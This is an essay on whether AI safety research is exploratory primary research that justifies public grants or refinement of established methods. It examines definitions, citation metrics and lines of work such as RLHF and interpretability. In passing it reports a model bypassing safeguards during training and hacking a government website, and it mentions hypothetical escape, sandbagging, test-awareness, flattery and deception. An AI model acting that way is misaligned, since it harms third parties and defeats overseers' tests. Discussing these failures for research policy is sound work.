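# Is AI safety research primary research that warrants public grants, or refinement of existing methods?

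## What is the question, and why does public money turn on it?

AI safety research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. Most of it now concerns general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The companies that build these models do some of the research, and universities, non-profits and government institutes do the rest. Governments provide part of the money, often as grants, which fund research without buying its results.

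The usual case for public grants applies to primary research, which is exploratory work that seeks new knowledge or a new method and whose outcome nobody can foresee. The case is weaker for refinement, which improves an established method in steps that yield fairly predictable kinds of results, because a company with a product to improve usually has a reason to pay for that itself. Cristian Trout asked "Is AI safety research primary research?" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 article on insurance for the leading AI companies.

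Trout answered that not all AI safety research is primary research, since much of it makes marginal improvements to established techniques. But many experts doubt that such improvements will be enough as AI systems grow more capable, and some want to completely rethink how people build them, which would take breakthroughs. The fields that contribute to AI safety are also very young, and Trout concludes that there are many opportunities for primary research. He leaves open what mix of the two kinds of work the world will need, but he argues that we should "strongly suspect" that the market supplies too little exploratory work, and that public grants remain essential.

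"Suspect" is the right word, because Trout infers the shortfall from general features of research and does not measure it. A young field has a lot left to explore, but that doesn't show that nobody will pay for the work.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI risks. His *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) mainly proposes an insurance mandate and mentions grants only in passing. The company did not fund the research, and Trout finished it before he joined, according to a note to the article. In any case, his employer would have an interest in the insurance rather than the grants.

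### The argument, step by step

Trout's reasoning uses terms from economics. A fixed upfront cost is paid before any return comes in and stays the same however much the payer later sells. Shooting a film, for example, costs the same whether a hundred people buy tickets or a million. A spillover is a benefit to people who did not pay for it. Trout mentions headlights that do not blind oncoming traffic, which the car's buyer pays for and which help oncoming drivers see better.

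Appropriability is the degree to which whoever pays for research can capture its benefits. A bakery that develops a better dough and keeps the recipe secret captures most of the gain. If it discovers that people will queue for bread at five in the morning, it captures much less, because rivals can see its opening hours and copy them. A public good is something, such as a street lamp, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Published research comes close to being a public good, but research that a company keeps to itself does not while it remains secret.

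With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Primary research has large spillovers, and its costs are fixed and fall up front. Whether this is true, and how far it reaches, depends on the answer to a more general question: why do governments pay for research at all?
2. Firms therefore do less primary research than would be worth doing for society as a whole. For AI this turns on which safety research the companies would fund anyway.
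3. Some AI safety research is primary. To check this one needs a definition of what separates primary research from refinement, and then an estimate of how much of today's safety research is primary.
4. So public grants are warranted for that part. This step takes more than the other three can give it. A grant is wasted on a gap that governments already fill, and it achieves little if it only displaces money that a company or a charity would have spent. Some other instrument might also do the job better. What governments fund now, whether grants add research and how the alternatives compare all bear on it.

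Knowledge spillovers alone don't show that firms neglect safety research in particular. Trout supports the first premise partly by noting that economists find spillovers more often for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other kinds, and that AI safety research is mostly intangible, "like all AI R&D". The same reasoning applies to refinement and to capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more and on which companies already spend heavily.

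The difference lies in who gets hurt. Trout separates product accidents, which harm a firm's own customers, from non-product accidents, which harm third parties. A customer whose coding assistant introduces a disastrous bug can complain, sue or switch to another firm, so the firm has some reason to prevent the next bug. His example of a non-product accident, hypothetical when he wrote it, was a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has bought it, and commits cybercrimes. A fairly similar case came to light in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*: an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. No OpenAI customer was using the model, and the loss fell on a third party.

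*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, concludes that companies may have too little incentive to invest in research that would reduce harms when those harms fall on third parties, come late or are hard to trace to their source. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a related result in a theoretical model of a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may invest too little in safety because others keep part of the gain, but competition among the firms that buy from it generally pushes them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. So even in theory, the shortfall depends on a company's place in the supply chain.

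A company that pays for safety research can therefore lose the benefit in two ways. Rivals can learn what it found, or the research can protect people who are not its customers. If a technique protects only those people, the company could earn nothing from it even while keeping it secret.

### Why the answer matters for budgets

Governments have begun to spend substantial sums on AI safety, and they are under pressure to spend more. Singapore convened researchers in May 2026, and the resulting document, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is explicitly meant to drive public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with capabilities. On 24 October 2026 the British government set out a package of around £600 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.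 Most of it is for defence against biological and cyber threats. An extra £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most powerful models before release.

Testing one model after another for the same dangers is at least partly routine work. If only primary research deserved public money, some of that £120 million would be hard to justify with the standard argument, and funders would have to find another argument or cut the budget.

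### What safety researchers do

"AI safety research" is a loose term for several different activities, and the answer to Trout's question may differ between them.

The most commercially familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they rated well. In some later variants, another model does part of the rating. Bengio and colleagues describe RLHF as the principal way of making models helpful and harmless, with the well-known flaw that human approval is an imperfect guide to good behaviour, so a model trained on it can learn to flatter. Their example is a chatbot that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

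Robustness research tries to make good behaviour hold in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack. The main technique is adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks that make a model misbehave and then train the model to handle them properly. An attack might be a forbidden request written in Morse code or in a language that was rare in the training data. Attackers keep finding new attacks, and a recent crowd-sourced effort gathered over 60,000 successful ones on leading models.

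Interpretability is the study of how a trained model's internal workings produce its outputs. This is hard because a model's knowledge is spread across billions or trillions of numbers, so nobody can look up the reason for an answer. Some researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism. Others do what *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) calls pragmatic interpretability, using lighter tools to work on specific problems, such as detecting a hidden goal.

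A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes categories for tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge and of how well a model can carry out long, complex tasks on its own. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when making decisions about model releases, though models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

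Other research aims to design systems with formal guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system will satisfy a stated safety condition. So far, the proofs assume that the system will be used under the same conditions in which it was tested, and the methods do not scale to large models. ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research, funds this kind of work. Its *Funded projects* lists teams in formal verification and in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics.

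Some of these activities are much closer than others to the products that companies sell. Bengio and colleagues find that almost all leading models use adversarial training, while interpretability and formval verification have seen little use in production systems. But use is a poor measure of how much companies spend on each. Google DeepMind, for example, has an interpretability team.

### Who does the work

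*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of how AI safety research relates to AI ethics research, collected papers from organisations that give a fair idea of the range of groups doing safety research. They include companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta), academic groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute.

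The number of people involved is uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there are about 600 full-time technical workers in 67 active organisations, with growth of roughly 21% a year. The figures are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published output and, for each organisation, what the post calls an intuitive guess. They are probably too low for the companies. The post counted 30 people at Google DeepMind, but a commenter put its safety team at 40 or more. The count also leaves out company staff who work on safety only some of the time, and the post acknowledges that there may be many of them. Another commenter, judging by how much earlier counts had to be raised, suggested that the total could be too low by 50 to 100%. I would rely on the number only as an order of magnitude. That limits its use here, because the employees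 it misses are the ones whose work companies already fund.

### Why the label may not settle it

The economic argument for a public grant depends on whether whoever pays for the research can capture the return, and novelty is only a rough guide to that. Trout's question instead treats being "primary" as what qualifies research for a grant.

Designing a headlight that does not blind oncoming drivers is incremental engineering, but the car's buyer gets little out of it. Much AI safety work may be similar. Running a well-understood test for biological-weapons knowledge on each new model requires few discoveries, yet the people it protects are mostly not customers of the company that would pay for it.

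*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the neglected work is applied. It cites lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers, over copyright, and over invented legal content. It contends that corporate laboratories still concentrate on theoretical risks and do too little research on systems already in use. I think the lawsuits also give companies a reason to do this research themselves, if they expect to lose in court. But if the paper is even half right, a grant programme that insisted on exploratory work would miss some of the worst gaps.

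*Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, supports a similar conclusion. It counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. It suggests that government is uniquely placed to put larger sums into very important areas that fail that test, such as supply-chain security, access control and interface hardening. Some of that work may need new ideas, but much of it looks like long, expensive engineering, where the case for public money depends more on the size and duration of the investment than on how exploratory the research is.

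Research can be both exploratory and practical. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* describes AI safety as a young science in which applied work has played a growing part. Its title links basic research to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a given setting. Trying to write a safety case can expose unanswered basic questions.

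Exploratory work can also be profitable. RLHF is now Trout's leading example of refinement, but it was once a new method that nobody could be sure would work. Companies went on to refine it extensively, and it remains central to the systems they sell. Its inventors had also published it, so the benefits spilled over to rivals, who could build on it without paying for the original research. Whether it needed a grant depends on whether its funders could expect to keep a large enough share of the gain to make them pay for it themselves.

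## What separates primary research from refinement?

The history of RLHF shows that neither "primary research" nor "refinement" permanently describes a method. The label has to describe a particular project at a particular time, and a funder needs a way to apply it before the results are in.

"Primary research" more commonly means collecting original data, for example by interviewing people, rather than reading what others have collected. This is the usual meaning in market research and the social sciences, and it is unrelated to Trout's question. A company that pays people to rate its chatbot's answers does primary research in this sense, even if the work is routine.

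### The official definitions

Statisticians in many countries sort research with the help of the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a set of guidelines from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It has three categories:

- Basic research uses experiment or theory mainly to find out what underlies the things we observe, and the researchers have no particular use for the answer in mind.
- Applied research is also original investigation in search of new knowledge, but it aims mainly at a specific practical goal.
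- Experimental development draws on research and practical experience, and adds to them, in order to make new products or processes or to improve existing ones.

In one of the manual's examples, studying how a class of reactions forms polymers under various conditions is basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to yield a polymer of a given strength is applied research, and scaling up the tuned process from the laboratory is experimental development.

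Trout's distinction only partly matches these categories. Refinement is mostly experimental development, though some is applied research. Primary research can be basic or applied, because someone with a practical goal may still have no idea whether any approach will work.

Most AI safety research is not basic research under the strict definition, because preventing harm is itself a use. The OECD similarly classifies research into how spammers operate as applied research when the aim is to reduce spam.

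But the OECD also recognises "oriented" basic research, which people carry out expecting it to produce a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Its example is research with the general aim of saving energy but no specific use in mind. A study of how language models store facts, done in the hope of eventually making them safer, would seem to fit. A project to build a lie detector for one company's model would be applied research. The two teams might run nearly the same experiments, so the distinction depends largely on their intentions, which grant applicants can describe in more than one way.

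Before any of these labels applies, the work has to count as research and development at all. For that it must meet five criteria:

- Novel: it aims at new findings. For a business, this means findings that are new to the firm and not already in use in its industry.
- Creative: it rests on original ideas that are not obvious.
- Uncertain: nobody can say precisely at the outset what the outcome or the cost will be.
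- Systematic: it follows a plan and a budget, and somebody keeps records.
- Transferable or reproducible: others could use the results or obtain them again.

Doubt about how much time or money a project will take is enough uncertainty, even if everyone expects the project to succeed. Much refinement therefore meets the five criteria, which separate both refinement and primary research from routine work but not from each other.

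The OECD's definition of research excludes routine tests, even when research staff run them, and data collection that is not an integral part of a research project. Software counts only if finishing it depends on a scientific or technological advance, which rules out standard security checks and most debugging. In medicine, an ordinary blood test is not research, but a special programme of blood tests on patients who take a new drug is. Running a standard safety test on one more AI model looks rather like the ordinary blood test, while inventing a new kind of test looks like research.

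The OECD's novelty criterion gives an odd result when companies keep their methods secret. If two AI companies work out the same unpublished training method a year apart, the second faces as much uncertainty as the first did, but its findings are not new under the OECD's wording because they are already in use in the industry. The manual was written to measure national spending, so the statisticians had no need to settle such cases, but a funder who borrows its categories has to decide how to treat them.

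### Stokes, March and Kuhn

Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, objected to placing all research on a single line from basic to applied. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether practical use inspires it. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his work on the structure of the atom, while Thomas Edison sought only practical use in his work on electric lighting. Louis Pasteur sought both, helping to found microbiology while working on practical problems such as spoilage in wine and beer. Stokes called this combination use-inspired basic research.

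To classify a safety project, one would ask whether it tries to explain something general about how AI systems work, and whether anybody needs that explanation. A study of why models learn to flatter their users could meet both criteria. A team that tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one that produces the least flattery is working as Edison did, looking for what works rather than for a general explanation.

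Edison's laboratory tested a huge range of materials for a lamp filament without knowing whether any would last, so this kind of work is not the same as refinement. Stokes shows that research can be fundamental even when it has a use in mind, but his quadrants sort projects by aim, not by how uncertain the outcome is.

James March came closer to Trout's distinction, and used the word "refinement", in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He contrasted exploitation, which refines what an organisation already knows how to do, with exploration, which tries new alternatives. Exploitation brings fairly near and predictable returns, while the returns to exploration are uncertain, distant and often negative.

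March worried that organisations drift towards exploitation because it rewards them sooner. A safety team may know that another batch of training examples will cut harmful answers by a tenth before next month's release. A different way of training might do far better, or turn out worse than the existing method after two years of work. Each month the team has a good reason to choose the examples. A project's place on March's scale depends on whether the team is improving something that already works or trying something that could well leave it worse off. The answer also depends on the organisation, since a method that is new to one laboratory may be familiar to another.

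Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, applied the distinction to whole fields. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described normal science as work under a paradigm, a shared achievement from which researchers learn which problems matter and what a solution looks like. They solve puzzles and often know roughly what answer to expect. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools dispute the basics and each writer starts again from the foundations, as writers on light did before Newton.

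The test here is whether other researchers would agree on what counts as success for a safety project. They would mostly agree if the project measures how often a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. If researchers claim to have found a model's true goals, others might not even agree on what the claim means. A field without that agreement has a lot of exploring to do, and it may not lead anywhere.

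Normal science also includes more than refinement, since a well-defined problem can remain unsolved despite every attempt. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) cites findings by Wuestman and colleagues that most scientific breakthroughs answer an existing question and fit in with the current literature.

Stokes, March and Kuhn can classify the same project differently. If a team uses an established interpretability tool to find out how a model does arithmetic, Stokes would probably call the work fundamental research, while March would probably call it the exploitation of a known technique. Kuhn would probably call it a puzzle in normal science if the field agrees on what an explanation should look like.

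### Can citations measure it?

All these tests require judgement, so a numerical measure would be convenient. The best-known candidate is the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith designed for patents in 2017. Other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*). The index is based on the idea that when a paper opens a new direction, later researchers cite it without citing the older work it built on.

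For a given paper, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

The result runs from −1, for a paper that entirely consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that entirely displaces it. With counts of 60, 20 and 20, the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4, so the paper counts as disruptive. With counts of 10, 60 and 130, it is (10 − 60) / 200 = −0.25. Most people who cite this second paper also cite the earlier work.

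Funk and Owen-Smith's formula lowers a paper's positive score when many later papers cite its references but not the paper itself. Leibel and Bornmann point out that when the score is negative, these later papers wrongly raise it toward zero. If their number, *c*, rises from 130 to 430 in the second case, the score moves from −0.25 to −0.1, and the paper looks less consolidating only because more later papers did not cite it.

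A paper can also score highly with very few citations. Larrègue and Gingras note that a paper can score 0.33 with only three later papers, two that cite it alone and one that cites it along with its references. When they reanalysed data from a study that linked disruptive papers to younger scientists, Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. China ranked 66th, with 26.9%. Iraq is unlikely to lead the world in scientific breakthroughs, so the index is probably measuring something else. They suggest that authors in some countries may replace international references with local ones.

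Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, defend the index on narrower grounds, arguing that it measures how far a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. If so, it would miss the many exploratory papers that replace nothing. It is also unclear which kind of novelty the index rewards. Leibel and Bornmann describe one study in which papers with new methods tended to score higher and papers with new theories lower. In another, higher scores were associated with researchers' ratings of their own theoretical originality, but not with their ratings of their methodological originality.

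Missing references in the databases can also inflate the score. If a database lists no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked the originals of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, chosen at random, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

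This matters for the famous claim, reported by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk in *Nature* in 2023, that papers and patents had grown steadily less disruptive since the Second World War. Holst and colleagues replied that the decline mostly reflected better record-keeping, which had made false scores of 1 rarer over time. Park, Leahey and Funk answered in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a large decline remains even when they exclude papers without references, and that their critics' sample contained millions of editorials and obituaries, as well as some children's picture books.

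*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. The critics' university, VUB, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, although the critics claim only, in the title of their comment, that data faults "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline remains large. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 105 studies of the question and found that they largely agree on a decline, but Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors. The general trend may well survive. A single paper's score is much less reliable, since one gap in a database can raise it to the maximum, and a funder choosing between projects would rely on single scores.

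*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that changing citation habits confound comparisons of disruption scores over time. As reference lists grow longer, a later paper becomes more likely to cite both an earlier paper and one of that paper's references, which lowers the earlier paper's score regardless of what it contributed.

The disruption index provides very little information about a field only a few years old. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (Chen, Bornmann and Bu, 2025) compared early scores with final ones for millions of papers in economics, physics, immunology and nursing. A paper's classification as disruptive or consolidating was unstable after three years, but after ten it matched the final one more than 80% of the time. Five years were enough to identify 60 to 80% of the most disruptive and most consolidating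 papers. Much of the AI safety literature is younger than that, and a good deal of it appears as blog posts and preprints, which citation databases cover unevenly.

AI papers also tend to cite a few very popular works, such as the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the paper in the first example had cited it, and *c* were 50,000 instead of 20, the score would fall from 0.4 to about 0.0008 without any change in how people used the paper. Park and colleagues mention several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-moving fields, including AI. That could reflect real exploration, but it could also mean that a new field has little earlier literature to cite. A grant proposal has no citations, so the score can't be calculated for one.

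### Looking backwards from finished technology

Another way to find out what kind of research matters is to trace something useful back to its origins. Two American studies did this in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense started Project Hindsight to find out what its research spending had achieved. The project, which first reported in 1966, examined 20 weapon systems and identified about 700 research "events" that had made them better than the systems they replaced. About 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Undirected science, meaning research done without a practical use in mind, accounted for 0.3% of the events.

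The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of basic research, commissioned its own study, TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968). TRACES followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a chemistry technique called matrix isolation. Of about 340 key events, roughly 70% were research with no particular mission, 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development and application.

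Most of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked, though the results also suited the sponsors, and weapons may well differ from contraceptives in how much they owe to recent science. Hindsight covered about 20 years, and TRACES went back 50 years or more. According to TRACES, research with no mission peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, so a 20-year window would have missed the peak. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led Hindsight, acknowledged that if they had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, these would have overshadowed all the recent events on their list.

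Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks like primary research or refinement can depend on where its history starts. A history that began with the first commercial chatbots would consist largely of refinement by companies, while one that began in 2017 would include the experiments that showed that a neural network could be trained on human preferences to do complicated tasks. The formula that developers commonly use to turn people's choices between two answers into a score dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it as a contribution to the statistics of paired comparisons.

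Neither study shows how a government should divide its budget, because both started from successes and left out research that led nowhere. Exploratory research presumably fails more often.

### A checklist

A funder has to decide using what is known at the start. The OECD suggests sorting projects by how soon their results could be used and how wide the range of uses might be. A funder can also ask about the uncertainty that March and Trout both emphasise and about the novelty of the method, which makes four questions in total.

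| Question | Points to primary research | Points to refinement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain is the outcome? | Informed people disagree about whether it will work, or what they will find | They expect it to work and disagree about how well |
| How new is the method? | The team has to invent it or borrow it from a distant field | The team adjusts a method that it already uses |
| How broad is the later use? | Many systems or fields could draw on the result | It improves one system or product |
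| How far is it from a product? | Several further discoveries have to come first | A company could use it in its next release |

The answers will sometimes conflict, and they should not simply be added up. Uncertainty should count most, because research is exploratory when nobody can foresee its outcome. A new method is a strong sign of exploratory research but not a necessary one. Breadth of use and distance from a product are weaker signs. They bear more on whether whoever pays for the research could profit from it, which is a separate question that belongs with the reasons governments fund research.

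One of the OECD's examples of applied research makes a reasonable test. Plant scientists search the genomes of wild potatoes for blight-resistance genes that breeders can put into the potatoes people eat. The outcome is quite uncertain, since the team may find no useful gene, or one that the disease soon overcomes. The method is fairly standard. The likely use is narrow, mainly potatoes and perhaps tomatoes, which suffer from the same disease. The product is a long way off, because conventional breeding can take decades to move a gene from a wild potato into a marketable variety.

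The search still counts as primary research, even though the method is standard and the use is narrow, because nobody knows what the team will find. Once breeders have bred a working gene into one commercial variety, crossing it into another is refinement, because they know roughly what kind of potato they will get, even though the work may take ten years.

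## How much of today's safety research is primary?

Nobody has measured what share of today's safety research is primary. Several groups have counted AI safety papers by topic, but none has sorted them by whether anyone could have foreseen the kind of result they produced. We can get a rougher answer by applying the checklist, with the most weight on uncertainty, to each step in the history of four lines of work: RLHF and the methods that grew out of it, interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation, and systems with formal guarantees.

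### RLHF and its descendants

Riad Akrour and others had built systems that learned from human preferences before Paul Christiano and colleagues published their experiments in 2017. Those earlier systems learned small tasks by asking a person which of two attempts was better. Christiano's team acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach, but they made it work with deep neural networks, which could learn much more complicated behaviour. People watched pairs of short clips from an Atari game or a simulated robot and chose the better one. One network learned to predict their choices, and a second learned to behave in ways that the first scored highly.

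The main doubt was whether people could give enough feedback, since a deep network may need millions of steps of practice and nobody can judge that many. Christiano's team succeeded with human judgements on less than 1% of what the system did, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. An informed person could easily have predicted that this would fail, so the 2017 work counts as primary research even though it borrowed its basic method.

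The next step is harder to classify. OpenAI applied the method to language models, first for narrow tasks such as summarising text and, by early 2022, for following instructions of all kinds. In its tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The size of that gain was hard to foresee, but the team was adjusting a method it already had, and the result went into a commercial product almost at once.

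RLHF needs people who can judge a model's answers. As models improve, people struggle to rate outputs they don't fully understand, and collecting enough ratings may become too slow and expensive. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes this difficulty, which researchers call the scalable oversight problem.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and a model then picks the less harmful of two answers. The rest of the training is much the same as in earlier methods. Nobody could be sure that a model's judgement would be good enough to replace a person's, so the first attempt was exploratory in that one respect, but rewording the principles afterwards is refinement.

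Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published two years later, teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Both the rules and models that reasoned at length already existed. It was fairly safe to expect that learning the rules would help a model follow them, and the open question was how much. Deliberative alignment is therefore closer to refinement than Constitutional AI was.

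By 2026 some of this tuning no longer needed people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults in small language models, such as flattery and deception, with several benchmarks for each. The agents proposed a training method, tested it in about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to two days. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a technique from 2023. On power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly a 2023 variant that learns directly from people's choices without a separate scoring network. Work that a program can do by repeatedly trying to raise a benchmark score is a clear case of refinement.

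### Interpretability

The Circuits articles, which researchers at OpenAI began publishing in 2020, were primary research. The researchers examined an image-recognition network neuron by neuron. They found that one neuron that responded to cars drew on others that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels, and that it responded to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Earlier researchers had made pictures of what single neurons respond to, but working out a whole mechanism from the connections between neurons was much more ambitious. The articles presented their general claims, such as that the same circuits would turn up in different networks, as speculation.

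The approach ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first network's activity using only a few items at a time from a very large vocabulary. They hope each item will mean one thing.

The idea came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote a program that described nature photographs using only a few active elements at a time. The elements it learned resembled the edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex. In 2023 two groups applied the technique to language models and found many elements that a person could name. Borrowing from such a distant field is one of the checklist's signs of primary research, and the outcome was uncertain too.

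Since then, many researchers have taken up the technique. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 44 outputs on sparse coding in a single year, more than for any other interpretability agenda. A paper that reduces the compute needed to train the autoencoder, or makes its description of the network slightly more exact, is refinement.

Work on sparse autoencoders is an unusual kind of refinement, because the method has not yet been shown to work. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), in which the large American charitable funder Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million, noted that people had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that ignore a model's internals. It asked for ideas that went beyond sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a much simpler tool was better than sparse autoencoders at detecting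 harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on them.

With RLHF, researchers refined a method that already worked. With autoencoders, the next paper's result may be predictable while the value of the whole programme remains in doubt. The checklist applies to the individual project, so the next small improvement still counts as refinement. A company deciding whether to pay for that improvement would care about the doubt over the programme, because a better autoencoder is worth nothing to the company if autoencoders turn out to be useless.

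### Dangerous-capability evaluation

Testing for an ability for the first time can require a lot of invention. In an early example, Megan Kinniment and colleagues tested whether a language model could acquire money and computers, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. They built four AI agents and devised twelve relevant tasks, of which the agents could complete only the easiest. The researchers had to decide what such an ability would consist of, how to break it into tasks and how to give the model a fair chance. The last is difficult because a failure may reflect poorly designed software around the model rather than a limit of the model.

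Running the same twelve tasks on next month's model is routine testing, not research. Writing harder tasks once models begin to pass the old ones is refinement, since the team knows roughly what it will produce.

The field also has unsolved measurement problems. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Shallow Review* lists nine outputs on sandbagging and eleven on whether models understand their own situation, including whether they are being tested. If a model scores zero on a biology exam, it's hard to say what evidence would show that it wasn't sandbagging.

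Rare behaviour is another unsolved problem. If a model does something terrible once in a hundred million conversations, ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it. One of the topics Open Philanthropy marked as a favourite is estimating such tiny probabilities from the structure of a model's internal activity. Nobody knows whether this can work for the largest models, and an answer would be useful well beyond any single product. Judged by the checklist's four questions, the project looks like primary research on all but perhaps one.

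This label covers routine testing, refinement and primary research. To classify a grant, someone would have to ask what the evaluators planned to learn that they couldn't learn with the methods from the last round of tests.

### Systems with guarantees

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe" AI in 2024. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is accurate.

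Computer scientists have been proving things about programs since the 1960s, so the general method is much older than the other three lines, but its application to neural networks is more recent. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of networks that advise pilots on avoiding midair collisions. Each network had 300 hidden neurons. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody has specified exactly what it means for one to cause no harm.

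The world model is probably the hardest part. A proof that a chemical plant's controller will never let the pressure exceed a limit is only as reliable as the equations describing the plant, which engineers know fairly well. No comparable equations exist for what happens when a person reads a chatbot's medical advice and acts on it.

*Shallow Review* describes two versions of the agenda. An untrusted AI system could write code or a control policy together with a proof that it is safe, or a "gatekeeper" program could stand between the system and the world and let through only actions that come with a proof. These versions look more achievable because neither requires proving things about a whole language model. The review found only five outputs in the year to November 2025, and they leave the central question open. By the checklist, this is the most clearly primary of the four lines of research,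 because informed people disagree about whether it will work and several discoveries have to come before any general-purpose product. Some of the tasks are still refinement, such as making an existing proof checker run faster.

### Does a young field mean exploratory work?

Trout argues that AI safety has plenty of room for primary research because its fields began so recently, but some of his dates are wrong. In December 2025, he called the science of testing for dangerous capabilities "no more than a year old" and traced it to Kinniment's paper. His own footnote dates that paper to January 2024, and it first appeared a month earlier. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already argued for such tests in a 2023 paper, which Trout cites in another footnote. He also described research into overseeing untrusted AI systems as less than a year old, but the paper he traces it to came out in December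 2023, so he was off by at least a year.

His claim about interpretability is better supported, since his five years fit the Circuits articles. He has roughly the right decade for deep learning, but he begins it with a 2015 article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which reviewed work going back to the 1980s.

Correcting the dates would weaken Trout's argument only slightly, because a two-year-old science is still very young.

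The weaker step is inferring that research is exploratory because it is young. Proving things about programs is the oldest of the methods above, and its use on powerful AI is the most uncertain. Research on flattery in language models, by contrast, only got going around 2022, and Chen and colleagues roughly indicate how novel its ideas are. For comparison with their AI agents, they collected 30 training ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety. Language models with web access then scored ideas from 1 to 100 for how different they were from published work and how surprising a researcher would find them.

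The human ideas on flattery scored 36, and those on power-seeking scored 41. A score of 21 to 40 means a close variant of known work or a fairly obvious combination, and 41 to 60 covers most solid but incremental papers. The agents' best methods scored 39 and 42, which fall in the same ranges.

This is the closest we have to a measurement of novelty in safety research, and it covers a small part of the field. The researchers had at most eight hours per idea and had to aim at fixed benchmarks, conditions that favour low-risk ideas. The judges were all models from one company, and nobody has shown that their scores match those experienced researchers would give. Still, research on a topic only a few years old had already settled into a pattern of small variations.

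### What the counts show

Counts by topic at least show which areas have the most papers. The earliest is by Delaney and colleagues, who found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in the single category that fitted best. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

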